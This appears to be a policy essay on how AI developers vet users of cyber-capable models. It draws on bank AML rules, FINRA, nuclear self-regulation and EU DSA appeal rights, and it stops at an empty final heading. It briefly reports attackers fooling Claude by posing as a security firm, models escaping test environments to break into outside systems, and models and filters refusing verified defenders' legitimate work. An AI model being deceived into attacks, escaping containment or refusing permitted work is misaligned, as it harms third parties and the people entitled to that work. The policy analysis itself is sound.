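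If examiners stop punishing isolated mistakes, a bank has less to fear from one customer who turns out to be a launderer, so it should have less reason to de-risk. But the exporter might not benefit, because banks would have to watch higher-risk customers like her more closely. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) lists several matters the proposal doesn't cover, including changes to suspicious activity reports and more openness about how the authorities use those reports.

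In August FinCEN permanently stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to the government. A month later, Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, reported that FinCEN was preparing a rule on how banks must identify their clients and those clients' owners. So banks still have to find out who owns American companies, though the government no longer collects that information. AI developers could end up in a similar position if Congress ordered them to screen out foreign agents without giving them a way to check applicants against government records.

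### What a legal duty would add

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes bank-style duties for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. They would have to verify their customers, report high-risk ones and refuse any that the government names. The proposal sets a high threshold because covering every AI model would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. The scheme would screen people who train models, but someone misusing Mythos needs only an account, so a law on vetted access would have to apply to the developers.

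| | Vetting by developers now | Under a bank-style law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Company policy | A statute |
| Minimum checks | Each company sets its own | The same for every covered developer |
| Supervision | No examiner has legal power over admissions | Examiners can read files and impose penalties |
| Reports to the authorities | Mostly voluntary | Compulsory above a set level of suspicion |
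| Reasons for refusal | The company decides what to disclose | Still up to the company, except where the law forbids disclosure |
| Legal penalty for wrongful refusal | None in most cases | Still none in most cases |

The statute would give developers a limited public mandate to vet users. Congress would have required them to check applicants without deciding which hospital should get a model first. Banks keep a lot of similar discretion. According to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*, the 2026 proposal is based on the Treasury's belief that financial institutions are best placed to judge their own risks, and it includes a warning to examiners not to substitute their judgment for a bank's reasonable program. Cordelli would object to an AI law written that way, because a private company would still decide whatever the law left open.

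Common minimum rules would do the most to stop attackers who look for the weakest check. In the earlier example with one lax developer, raising it to the standard of the other four would leave the attacker with no chance at any of the five. The rules wouldn't stop attackers from using open-weight models, so they would be most effective while the best hacking models run only on developers' servers. Launderers have fewer alternatives, because moving large sums unnoticed usually requires a bank at some point.

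Penalties would have to be large enough to deter firms. *Closing the Gates on Money Laundering*, which proposes bank-style duties for technology companies that run virtual worlds, points out that big banks have often broken the rules again after paying fines. It suggests setting fines as a percentage of profits or making criminal liability more severe. For AI developers, heavier fines would be safest if they punished a badly run program, as in TD's case, rather than every failure to stop an attacker. A developer that could lose a tenth of its profits over one bad approval would have a strong reason to turn away its riskiest lawful applicants.

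### Secrecy and wrongful refusals

A legal duty could make private decisions harder to challenge. OpenAI now chooses not to tell some applicants why they failed. A law modeled on banks' reporting rules might forbid the company from telling them about a report that influenced the decision.

Some secrecy would be justified, because an attacker who learned that OpenAI had reported him could delete evidence or switch to another model. That risk doesn't arise when OpenAI refuses someone because her company is too new or her security is too weak. A statute could forbid developers to disclose reports while requiring them to give reasons for refusals that had nothing to do with suspicion. Attackers who received no reason might then infer that they were under suspicion, so the developer would need to send the same standard reply to some applicants it didn't suspect.

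Lawmakers can easily overlook refused applicants because gatekeeping theory mostly overlooks them too. In *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, Laidlaw (2010) observes that the traditional approach concentrates on the misconduct of the people being screened and pays little attention to their rights. She adds that private gatekeepers aren't bound by the public-service norms that bind officials. In *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of companies that police other companies, Rory Van Loo warns that a badly designed system of this kind creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

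Congress could reduce wrongful refusals by making supervisors look for them. Bank examiners concentrate on customers a bank should have reported or refused. An examiner of AI developers could also check a random sample of refusals, and ask for an explanation when a company has turned away every applicant from a particular country or profession. Another option, which Huang suggests, is to reduce a gatekeeper's liability, or make it depend on negligence, when strict checks would harm third parties. Under a negligence rule, a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing if an approved user turned out to be an attacker.

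### Monitoring use and sharing reports

A developer can usually see more of what its customers are doing than a bank can. The exporter's bank knows that $40,000 arrived from Ghana but has to infer what the money was for, while a developer can usually read a customer's requests and the model's answers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about thirty organizations. It banned the accounts, warned the affected organizations and contacted the authorities. Because it sees more, a developer could admit more applicants it has doubts about and remove those who misuse the model, whereas a bank might notice laundering only after the money has gone.

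Users can lie in their requests, though. The attackers in that case had told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defenses.

Reading users' requests to an AI model is more intrusive than watching their payments, and information that companies report for one purpose can be used for another. *Trysts or Terrorists?* (Gordon, 2008) begins with Eliot Spitzer, then governor of New York, whose payments to an escort service came to light partly through bank reports designed to catch money launderers and terrorists. If an AI company reported a penetration tester's requests, the report could reveal her client's unrepaired security flaws to every agency with access to the database of reports. If the NSA had access, her client might worry about how it would use them.

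Banks also report into a shared system, which AI developers lack. If the exporter used three banks, their reports would all reach FinCEN, and an investigator could notice a pattern that no single bank could see. The law protects banks when they share certain suspicions with one another. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to report an applicant with suspicious paperwork. An attacker could ask one developer's model to map a network, another's to find a flaw in it and a third's to write the exploit, and each company might see only ordinary security work.

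Congress could set up a similar system for AI misuse, but an agency would need enough staff to read the reports. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Collaborative Gatekeepers* warns that finance professionals might send regulators more cases than they could analyze. If one analyst could read 30 suspicious activity reports a day for 250 days a year, reading every report from fiscal 2023 once would take more than 600 analysts. FinCEN has about 300 employees. Other agencies also search its database, but banks have little reason to limit what they send, since they risk a penalty for missing a report and almost never for filing an unnecessary one.

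An AI reporting law could avoid some of this by listing the specific events developers must report, such as a user trying to attack a live system after failing to show permission, or a rejected applicant coming back under a false name. The agency could then tell developers which reports were useful, so that they could stop sending the other kinds.

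## Could a self-regulatory organization under public supervision issue the licenses?

American stockbrokers also have to report suspicious transactions, but most of the examiners who check on them work for a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Under the supervision of a government agency, FINRA decides who may work as a broker, writes rules for the trade and punishes people who break them. AI developers could set up a similar self-regulatory organization to vet their users. It could draw on what developers know about their models, and applicants it refused could still appeal to a public agency.

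FINRA licenses its own members and their staff, and the members help choose its board. An AI body would instead license its members' customers, so the people it turned away would have no say in running it unless the law gave them one.

### How FINRA works

By 1938 thousands of American brokers traded outside the stock exchanges, too many for the four-year-old Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police alone. The Maloney Act, passed that year, let them form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their own members. The main one merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

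Membership was optional at first, but members could refuse to give outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Since 1983 federal law has required nearly every firm that trades with the public to join. FINRA now oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 people who work for them.

To register, a broker must have a firm sponsor her, submit her fingerprints, disclose any criminal record and pass examinations. She usually doesn't have to retake the examinations if she changes firms. Anyone can look up her disciplinary history online.

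Member firms pay for all this through fees, and FINRA receives no tax money. Its bylaws require more governors from outside the industry than from inside it.

The SEC controls FINRA's rules. FINRA has to submit proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment before approving or rejecting them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. In Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026), the law professor Andrew Tuch stresses that every text governing FINRA came either from Congress or from a process the SEC supervised.

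### One firm's appeal

Suppose FINRA accuses a small brokerage of taking money from its customers' accounts.

1. FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint, and the firm sees the evidence and answers it.
2. A panel, normally a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, holds a hearing. It orders the firm's expulsion and explains why in writing.
3. The firm appeals to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, where people from outside the industry outnumber insiders. The firm stays in business while it waits.
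4. The council upholds the expulsion, which now takes effect unless the SEC agrees to postpone it.
5. The firm asks the SEC to review the case. The SEC can cancel or reduce the penalty but can't increase it, so the firm doesn't risk a harsher one by appealing.
6. If the SEC rules against the firm, it can go to a federal appeals court.

A firm that FINRA refuses to admit has similar rights. The statute requires FINRA to tell the firm the specific grounds, hear its answer and keep a record, and the firm can ask the SEC to review the refusal. No AI developer has promised a refused applicant any of these rights.

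The weak point is the gap between the fourth and fifth steps. A brokerage can't lawfully trade with the public once FINRA has expelled it, and SEC review can take more than a year, so a firm that wins may have no customers left by then.

### Limits on delegating public power

The Constitution limits the government power Congress can give a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected to giving companies power over competitors whose interests often conflicted with theirs.

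Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices. This time the producers worked under a public commission that could approve, reject or change their proposals. The Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service in rural and poor areas. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Court accepted this 6–3 because the Federal Communications Commission makes the decisions.

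Unlike those cases, which concerned rules and budgets, *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerned a single firm. A FINRA panel had ordered that Alpine, a brokerage, be expelled and that it stop certain conduct in the meantime. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of violating the order to stop more than 35,000 times and began a faster proceeding that could have expelled it immediately. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that immediate expulsion was unconstitutional, because a private body would have put it out of business before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA could continue the proceeding but couldn't expel Alpine until the SEC had ruled or the deadline for Alpine to seek review had passed.

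The ruling was preliminary and covered only the fast procedure. But ordinary expulsions can also take effect before the SEC has ruled, so the reasoning may apply to them too. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

Horse racing has produced a similar dispute. Congress gave a private authority, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the power to write and enforce safety rules. An appeals court in New Orleans objected in 2022 that the FTC had too little control over the rules, so Congress let the FTC change them. In 2024 the same court accepted that change but objected that the authority could use its enforcement powers without the FTC's permission. Two other appeals courts sided with the authority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

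### When an AI body would need public review

These limits apply only to power that the government has delegated. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on their own to accept a common credential, Congress would not have delegated any power, and a penetration tester who was turned down couldn't use Alpine's argument.

She might have an argument under antitrust law instead. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct wires to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer, and wouldn't tell him why. The Supreme Court held in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that the exchange had broken antitrust law because it couldn't justify a joint refusal made without giving him notice or a hearing. Courts have since become more lenient toward joint refusals, but one by the largest AI developers would still carry some legal risk. Le360 reports that even a body set up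 by the industry itself would need a law, partly to protect its members from accusations of forming a cartel.

Once Congress made the credential compulsory, the constitutional limits would apply. A public agency would need the power to reject and change the criteria, and probably to review some exclusions before they took effect. Requiring prior review of every exclusion would be a mistake, because an attacker could then get access just by filing an appeal. The table sets out a more workable order.

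| Decision | What happens if everyone waits for public review | Suggested order |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal | The attacker gets in | The body refuses; the agency reviews within weeks |
| Withdrawal for a paperwork or security failure | A tester keeps working, usually at low risk | The agency reviews first |
| Withdrawal over a suspected attack | The attack continues | An agency official approves a suspension of a few days; review follows |

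An applicant refused a first credential loses nothing she already had, whereas Alpine stood to lose an existing business. The legal case for prior review is therefore strongest when a firm already depends on its credential. In the third row, the private body supplies the evidence, but a public official decides whether to cut off access. This should resolve most of the concern in *Alpine* and take hours rather than months.

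### FINRA's record

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about 7% of American financial advisers registered between 2005 and 2015 had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. Many firms hired them even though FINRA's register showed their records. An AI developer that wants the revenue might likewise overlook a user's bad record, so a shared credential for AI users would need someone with the power to suspend it.

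FINRA's predecessor, which ran the Nasdaq market, was also too close to its largest members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had coordinated their prices and that the association had failed to enforce its rules against them. It made the association give outsiders more power and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement.

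The private body had the market's data throughout, but two outside researchers and a public agency had to correct the problem. A self-regulatory body for AI would need to publish enough figures, such as approval rates by type of applicant, for researchers to do similar work.

Public supervision doesn't catch everything either. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA had missed chances to expose Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. SEC examiners had suspected him since 1997, but the agency did little about it for years. The record is a stronger argument for having two bodies that can correct each other than for trusting either one alone.

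The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws a stricter lesson from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Vetting users under agency-approved rules would be a fairly narrow role, but it would no longer be narrow if the organization also decided which capabilities are too dangerous for the public.

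### Why nuclear operators policed one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends inspectors, some on loan from other companies' plants, to each plant and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but at an annual meeting the chief executives learn how their plants compare.

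Plant performance improved substantially. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one by 2000. Over the same period, the plants' output rose from 56% to 88% of the maximum possible. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident. The economist Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that by many measures safety also improved at plants whose owners sold them to companies competing in electricity markets.

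INPO has missed serious problems too. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimeter of steel. INPO's inspections hadn't caught it, and the NRC had let the owner put off doing an inspection.

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained INPO's influence in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). An accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against the whole industry, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. But peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report on its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees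 thought INPO's power rested partly on the NRC's ability to step in.

| What helped INPO | Do AI developers share it? |
|---|---|
| One company's accident could hurt them all | Partly: a major attack could bring rules for everyone, but customers might also switch to a rival |
| Members mostly sold power in separate areas | No: developers compete for the same customers |
| A regulator could close a plant | Only through export controls, whose legal basis is unsettled |
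| Members bought insurance from a company they jointly owned | No comparable arrangement |
| Every operator belonged | No: some developers are abroad or release open-weight models |

There are at least signs of the first condition, since two companies' failures have helped raise doubts about the whole industry. Le360 reports that the debate over AI's risks has grown since early summer, driven by alarming statements from people in the industry and by a series of incidents, including several in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models left their test environments and broke into outside systems.

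Fear of a shared disaster, though, is a weaker motive for careful vetting than it was for reactor safety. A meltdown is easily traced to the reactor's operator, but investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, or whether he used one at all. A developer whose lax checks will probably go unnoticed has less to fear from a disaster, and its competitors have less reason to watch it.

### Self-regulation without legal force

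On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed to four layers of control: monitoring its models, having an internal team check the monitoring, hiring an independent auditor or evaluator, and appointing an independent board committee to oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments in full.

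None of the four layers mentions how a company chooses its users. An auditor could examine vetting as one of the controls against cyber misuse, but a company could leave it out. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the message to the companies as an instruction to press ahead, show optimism and police themselves. Trump seemed to agree, telling reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

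The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. American chemical companies adopted a safety code called Responsible Care, which had no penalties for members that ignored it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other companies. The code may have attracted companies that wanted the reputation of membership without doing the work. The AI accord adds outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at first, but it has no penalties either.

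The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Amodei, who signed it, was asking for legislation on testing and auditing by November.

### The planned standards body

Three of the signatories had already been planning something closer to FINRA. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that developers would fund and independent experts would mostly govern. Developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, and that critics thought it might leave Washington with the same power to switch models off and a smoother way to use it.

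The Trump administration was considering a similar regulator that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the regulator's success would depend on design choices officials and companies were then making.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in September it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. By late September they were going ahead without federal oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group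 Takes Shape*. The White House had told them to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four planned tasks for the body, and vetting users is not among them. The body would support outside testing, set guidelines for reporting incidents, define how voluntary commitments should work and decide who is qualified to audit a developer.

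If no agency supervised it, the body would resemble the coal producers of 1936 more than FINRA, except that nobody would have to obey it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected on CNBC to a small group of AI companies setting the rules for everyone. Brundage and colleagues anticipated this problem when they proposed a nonprofit to supervise AI auditors. They wanted it to move as fast as the private sector, but they thought its legitimacy would come from the government's final approval of its standards.

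### Regulatory markets and California's SB 813

Governments could also combine private staff with public control by using several private regulators instead of a single industry body. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license these regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one of them. The government would set the results it wanted, the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them, and any that failed would lose their licenses.

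For vetting, this might mean three licensed companies checking applicants for all developers. If one vetter misjudged a researcher, the researcher could go to another. But developers might hire whichever vetter approved the most paying customers. Credit-rating agencies had that problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

The government could limit this only by measuring the vetters' errors, and real attackers are too rare to measure them with. If ten out of 10,000 applicants are malicious, a vetter that approves 5% of malicious applicants will usually let in one or none, and so will a much worse vetter. But the agency could send in 200 test applicants with forged credentials. A vetter with a 5% error rate would approve about ten of them, and one with a 15% rate about thirty. The agency could measure wrongful refusals the same way, using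 test applicants with good but unusual records, such as self-taught researchers.

California has adopted a small part of the idea. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are expert auditors of AI systems. Developers may pay these auditors market rates, but can't make the payment depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation, for example over a conflict of interest.

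The law doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor, and it doesn't create a license for models or users. An audit counts as relevant evidence if someone sues the developer over harm, but it doesn't settle the case. The first version of the bill, in 2025, would have given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a January 2026 version that would have created a state commission on AI standards, and names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source.

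A California State Senate press release describes the law's framework as voluntary. A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. Together, the two laws could give Californians auditors who can check whether a developer follows its own vetting rules, but a hospital that a developer has refused access still couldn't require an auditor to review its case.

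### A shared vetting body

A body that vetted users would need stronger powers than any of these. Suppose Congress required every company that offers a listed hacking capability in the United States to join such a body. The independent researcher who had trouble getting into OpenAI's program would apply to the body once. It would judge the application by published criteria that a public agency had approved, including how much a record of reported flaws counts toward approval.

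If she qualified, every member would have to accept her credential at its stated level, as brokerages accept a broker's exam results. Each developer would still monitor her work, and could ask the organization to suspend her if her requests began to look like an attack. The credential would show only that she was safe to serve, so developers wouldn't have to provide scarce computing power to her for free.

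If the body refused her, it would have to give specific reasons within a fixed time, and she could appeal to the agency at little cost. In cases involving secret intelligence, the agency would check the government's records itself and tell the body only whether to proceed.

Developers would hold a minority of the seats on the board. The rest would go to independent experts and to groups with a stake in the decisions, such as hospitals, water companies, open-source maintainers and security researchers without large employers. These groups should choose their own representatives, because a board member chosen by Anthropic or OpenAI may be reluctant to vote against that company.

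#### Capture

Members could dominate an AI body more easily than they can dominate FINRA. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can risk offending one of them. An AI body funded equally by five developers would get a fifth of its budget from each, and a threat to leave would frighten its staff. Congress could prevent this by making membership compulsory and setting the fees in law.

Hospitals and banks holding outside seats might also favor criteria that smaller applicants couldn't meet. The agency would have to look at who the criteria exclude before approving them, and the public figures on approvals would help.

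#### Slowness

The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a proposed FINRA rule after publishing it, and with extensions it can take up to 240. If a vetting body had to wait eight months for permission to restrict a new capability, other developers might have the same capability by then.

Finance offers a partial solution. Some FINRA rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI body could restrict access to a newly discovered capability the same way, but the restriction would end automatically unless the agency approved it. Permanent criteria could go through the slower process. Individual applications should move faster than at a government agency, since the body could hire more reviewers without waiting for Congress and pay them industry salaries.

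#### A single point of exclusion

An applicant whom the body refused would have no other developer to try. With the error rates in the earlier example, the body would refuse 20% of legitimate applicants. If half of them appealed and the agency corrected four out of five of those refusals, 12% of legitimate applicants would still lack access, most of them because they never appealed. If all the refused applicants appealed, only 4% would still lack access.

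Appeals would also let in a few attackers. If half of the refused attackers appealed and 2% of those appeals succeeded, the share of attackers with access would rise from 5% to about 6%. That increase seems acceptable in exchange for cutting wrongful refusals from 20% to 12%, at least for moderately dangerous capabilities.

The body could reduce the problem further by letting developers admit people without the credential to the lower tiers. Developers would still have to accept anyone who had it, and would be responsible for the result if they admitted someone who didn't. For the most dangerous tier, one attacker could do enough harm to justify requiring the credential for everyone.

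#### Non-members

For decades the SEC directly regulated brokers who stayed out of the private association, until Congress made them join. An AI law could similarly let the public agency vet the customers of a developer that objected on principle to joining the self-regulatory organization. xAI, for example, has not joined the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group.

Foreign developers are harder to reach. Hassabis wanted his tests to apply to every advanced model, including foreign and downloadable ones. TechCentral points out that he didn't explain how an American body would compel developers such as DeepSeek to take part. Congress could forbid American cloud companies from hosting a listed capability for users without credentials. This would affect businesses that run Chinese models on rented computers, but not people who run downloaded copies on their own computers.

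## What is owed to refused applicants while companies still decide?

Congress hasn't created a licensing agency or a shared vetting body, so when OpenAI refuses the independent researcher, she has only the procedure OpenAI offers her. The company owes her a fair procedure even if it should eventually lose the power to refuse her, just as a caretaker government has to treat people fairly until it leaves office.

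If OpenAI's reviewer has to write down why he refused an applicant, he can't easily refuse her on a whim, and she has a chance to show that he was wrong, as the test of contestability requires. A future agency that takes over these decisions could also compare what applicants submitted with what they later did, and use the files to learn rather than guess which evidence predicts misuse.

Fair procedures might make private control more acceptable and so reduce the pressure on Congress to replace it. But denying refused applicants recourse to keep up that pressure would make them suffer for Congress's delay.

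### Reported mistakes

OpenAI has admitted one set of errors, in which a verification fault led it to remove some users' Daybreak Blue access. *Cyber Safety*, its guide for developers, also acknowledges that OpenAI may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Most of the other evidence of errors comes from users.

Anthropic approved one researcher whom OpenAI didn't. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, he wrote that OpenAI's website kept telling him to retry, although its support staff said retries weren't possible. OpenAI approved a colleague on his team after a few attempts on different devices. That suggests a technical fault rather than a judgment about his work, but support couldn't tell him which was the cause. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user reported losing access in July 2026 only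 because the account no longer had an eligible paid plan. After the user bought one and reapplied, the website neither approved nor clearly refused the application.

A recruiter of security specialists described a different kind of error in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. The recruiter had pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs that involve authorized hacking. OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse", then rejected an appeal with a form letter that ruled out further appeals. Users were making such complaints before the cyber program began. In a 2025 thread, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user said that OpenAI had refused access without giving a reason after an outside company had confirmed the user's identity.

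Anthropic's filters also block legitimate users, though at least one was approved quickly. A researcher wrote in AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked a request in the morning and Anthropic approved them for its program that afternoon.

Models can still refuse approved users. In July the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported complaints that a model might fully answer a verified user's request one day and refuse the same request another day. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said that testers can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

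These cases show that AI companies sometimes block legitimate people, but not how often. People post when something goes wrong, nobody outside the companies has checked their stories, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for refusing some of them. OpenAI also runs a public forum where users can complain, so the number of complaints there doesn't show that it makes more mistakes than Anthropic or Google. Nearly all these cases concern cybersecurity, so they are a poor guide to refusals in biology, where institutions usually apply on scientists' behalf.

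### Criteria and reasons

The first safeguard is published criteria. A developer would have to list the evidence it accepts, state how much each kind counts, and announce changes before applying them. Anthropic's requirements for small testing firms come close to this standard. For the independent researcher, OpenAI might state that five confirmed reports of flaws in widely used software are enough proof of experience. It could still make exceptions if it explained how to request them.

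A refused applicant should also get a reason. American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must give specific reasons or tell her how to get them. It can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or scored too low. If it relied on a credit report, it must name the company that supplied the report, so that she can get a copy and correct any mistakes.

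OpenAI's message that an applicant's identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible" would fail that standard. A better notice would say that the identity check failed, name Persona as the company that ran it, and explain how to correct a mistake in Persona's data.

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets a similar rule for companies that host what users post. They must explain decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge it. But a legal duty doesn't guarantee good explanations. The German regulator's investigations in 2025 focused mainly on companies that had poorly implemented the DSA's rules on reasons, complaints and reports of illegal content (Bundesnetzagentur,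 2026).

Anthropic publishes five grounds on which it may turn an organization down: the nature of its work, trouble confirming who it is, its legal and political environment, whom it ultimately serves, and the tier it wants. The legal and political ground includes the risk that someone could compel the organization to hand over its access. Anthropic doesn't promise to tell an applicant which ground applied, though adding that to the refusal email would take very little effort.

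### A second decision

When an applicant disputes a refusal, someone with the power to reverse it should review it. OpenAI's support staff lack that power. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to offer this kind of review. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*, users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and a platform may not leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software.

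Platforms often reverse their decisions when users appeal. The European Commission reported that users have appealed 165 million decisions through these systems since the rules took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard calculated in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that in the second half of 2025 the largest platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, or 39.1%. The platforms supplied these figures, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of them. People tend to appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate for all decisions is probably much lower.

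An AI developer would have far fewer complaints to handle. If it refused 2,000 legitimate applicants a year, half of them asked for a review, and each review took two hours, the reviews would occupy about one full-time employee.

A reviewer in another department would be better than the person who made the first decision, but both would answer to the same executives. Article 21 of the DSA therefore lets users take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays most of the cost, and the ruling doesn't bind it. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that nine such bodies now exist. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights, so they have an interest in the system's success.

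User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. That figure overstates how often platforms were wrong, because User Rights usually ruled for the user when a platform failed to send the disputed material. When it did a full legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time. Another body, Appeals Centre Europe, sided with users in 59% of the roughly 3,000 cases where it could see the material, but it had to decide more than 7,000 others without seeing it.

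These bodies have struggled most with platforms that don't cooperate. In its first report, Appeals Centre Europe said that YouTube had sent it no content, so it could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. According to Black Belt News Network, YouTube replied that the center lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data. An AI developer could raise the same objection to sharing details of clients' unrepaired flaws, so it and the reviewer should agree on security rules before the first case.

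Compliance varies even more. TikTok handled the disputed content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. Yet Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so would break the law. Meta created the board in 2020 and funds it through a trust, which also gave Appeals Centre Europe a startup grant, according to Tech Policy Press' *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. An AI developer could make the same promise about individual refusals and fund the reviewer through a trust, so that it can't easily cut off the funding.

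The board's best-known case resembles a withdrawal of access. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely. The board agreed that he had broken the rules, but held that the company couldn't suspend him without a time limit or criteria for lifting the suspension. Facebook then set a two-year term. A researcher who loses Daybreak Blue over an "eligibility or policy decision" could likewise ask for a stated rule and a date or condition for regaining access.

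The board would be a poor model for ordinary refusals because it chooses its cases. In 2022 it received more than a million appeals and published about a dozen decisions. An AI reviewer would receive perhaps a few hundred appeals a year, so it could hear them all.

### Deadlines and published counts

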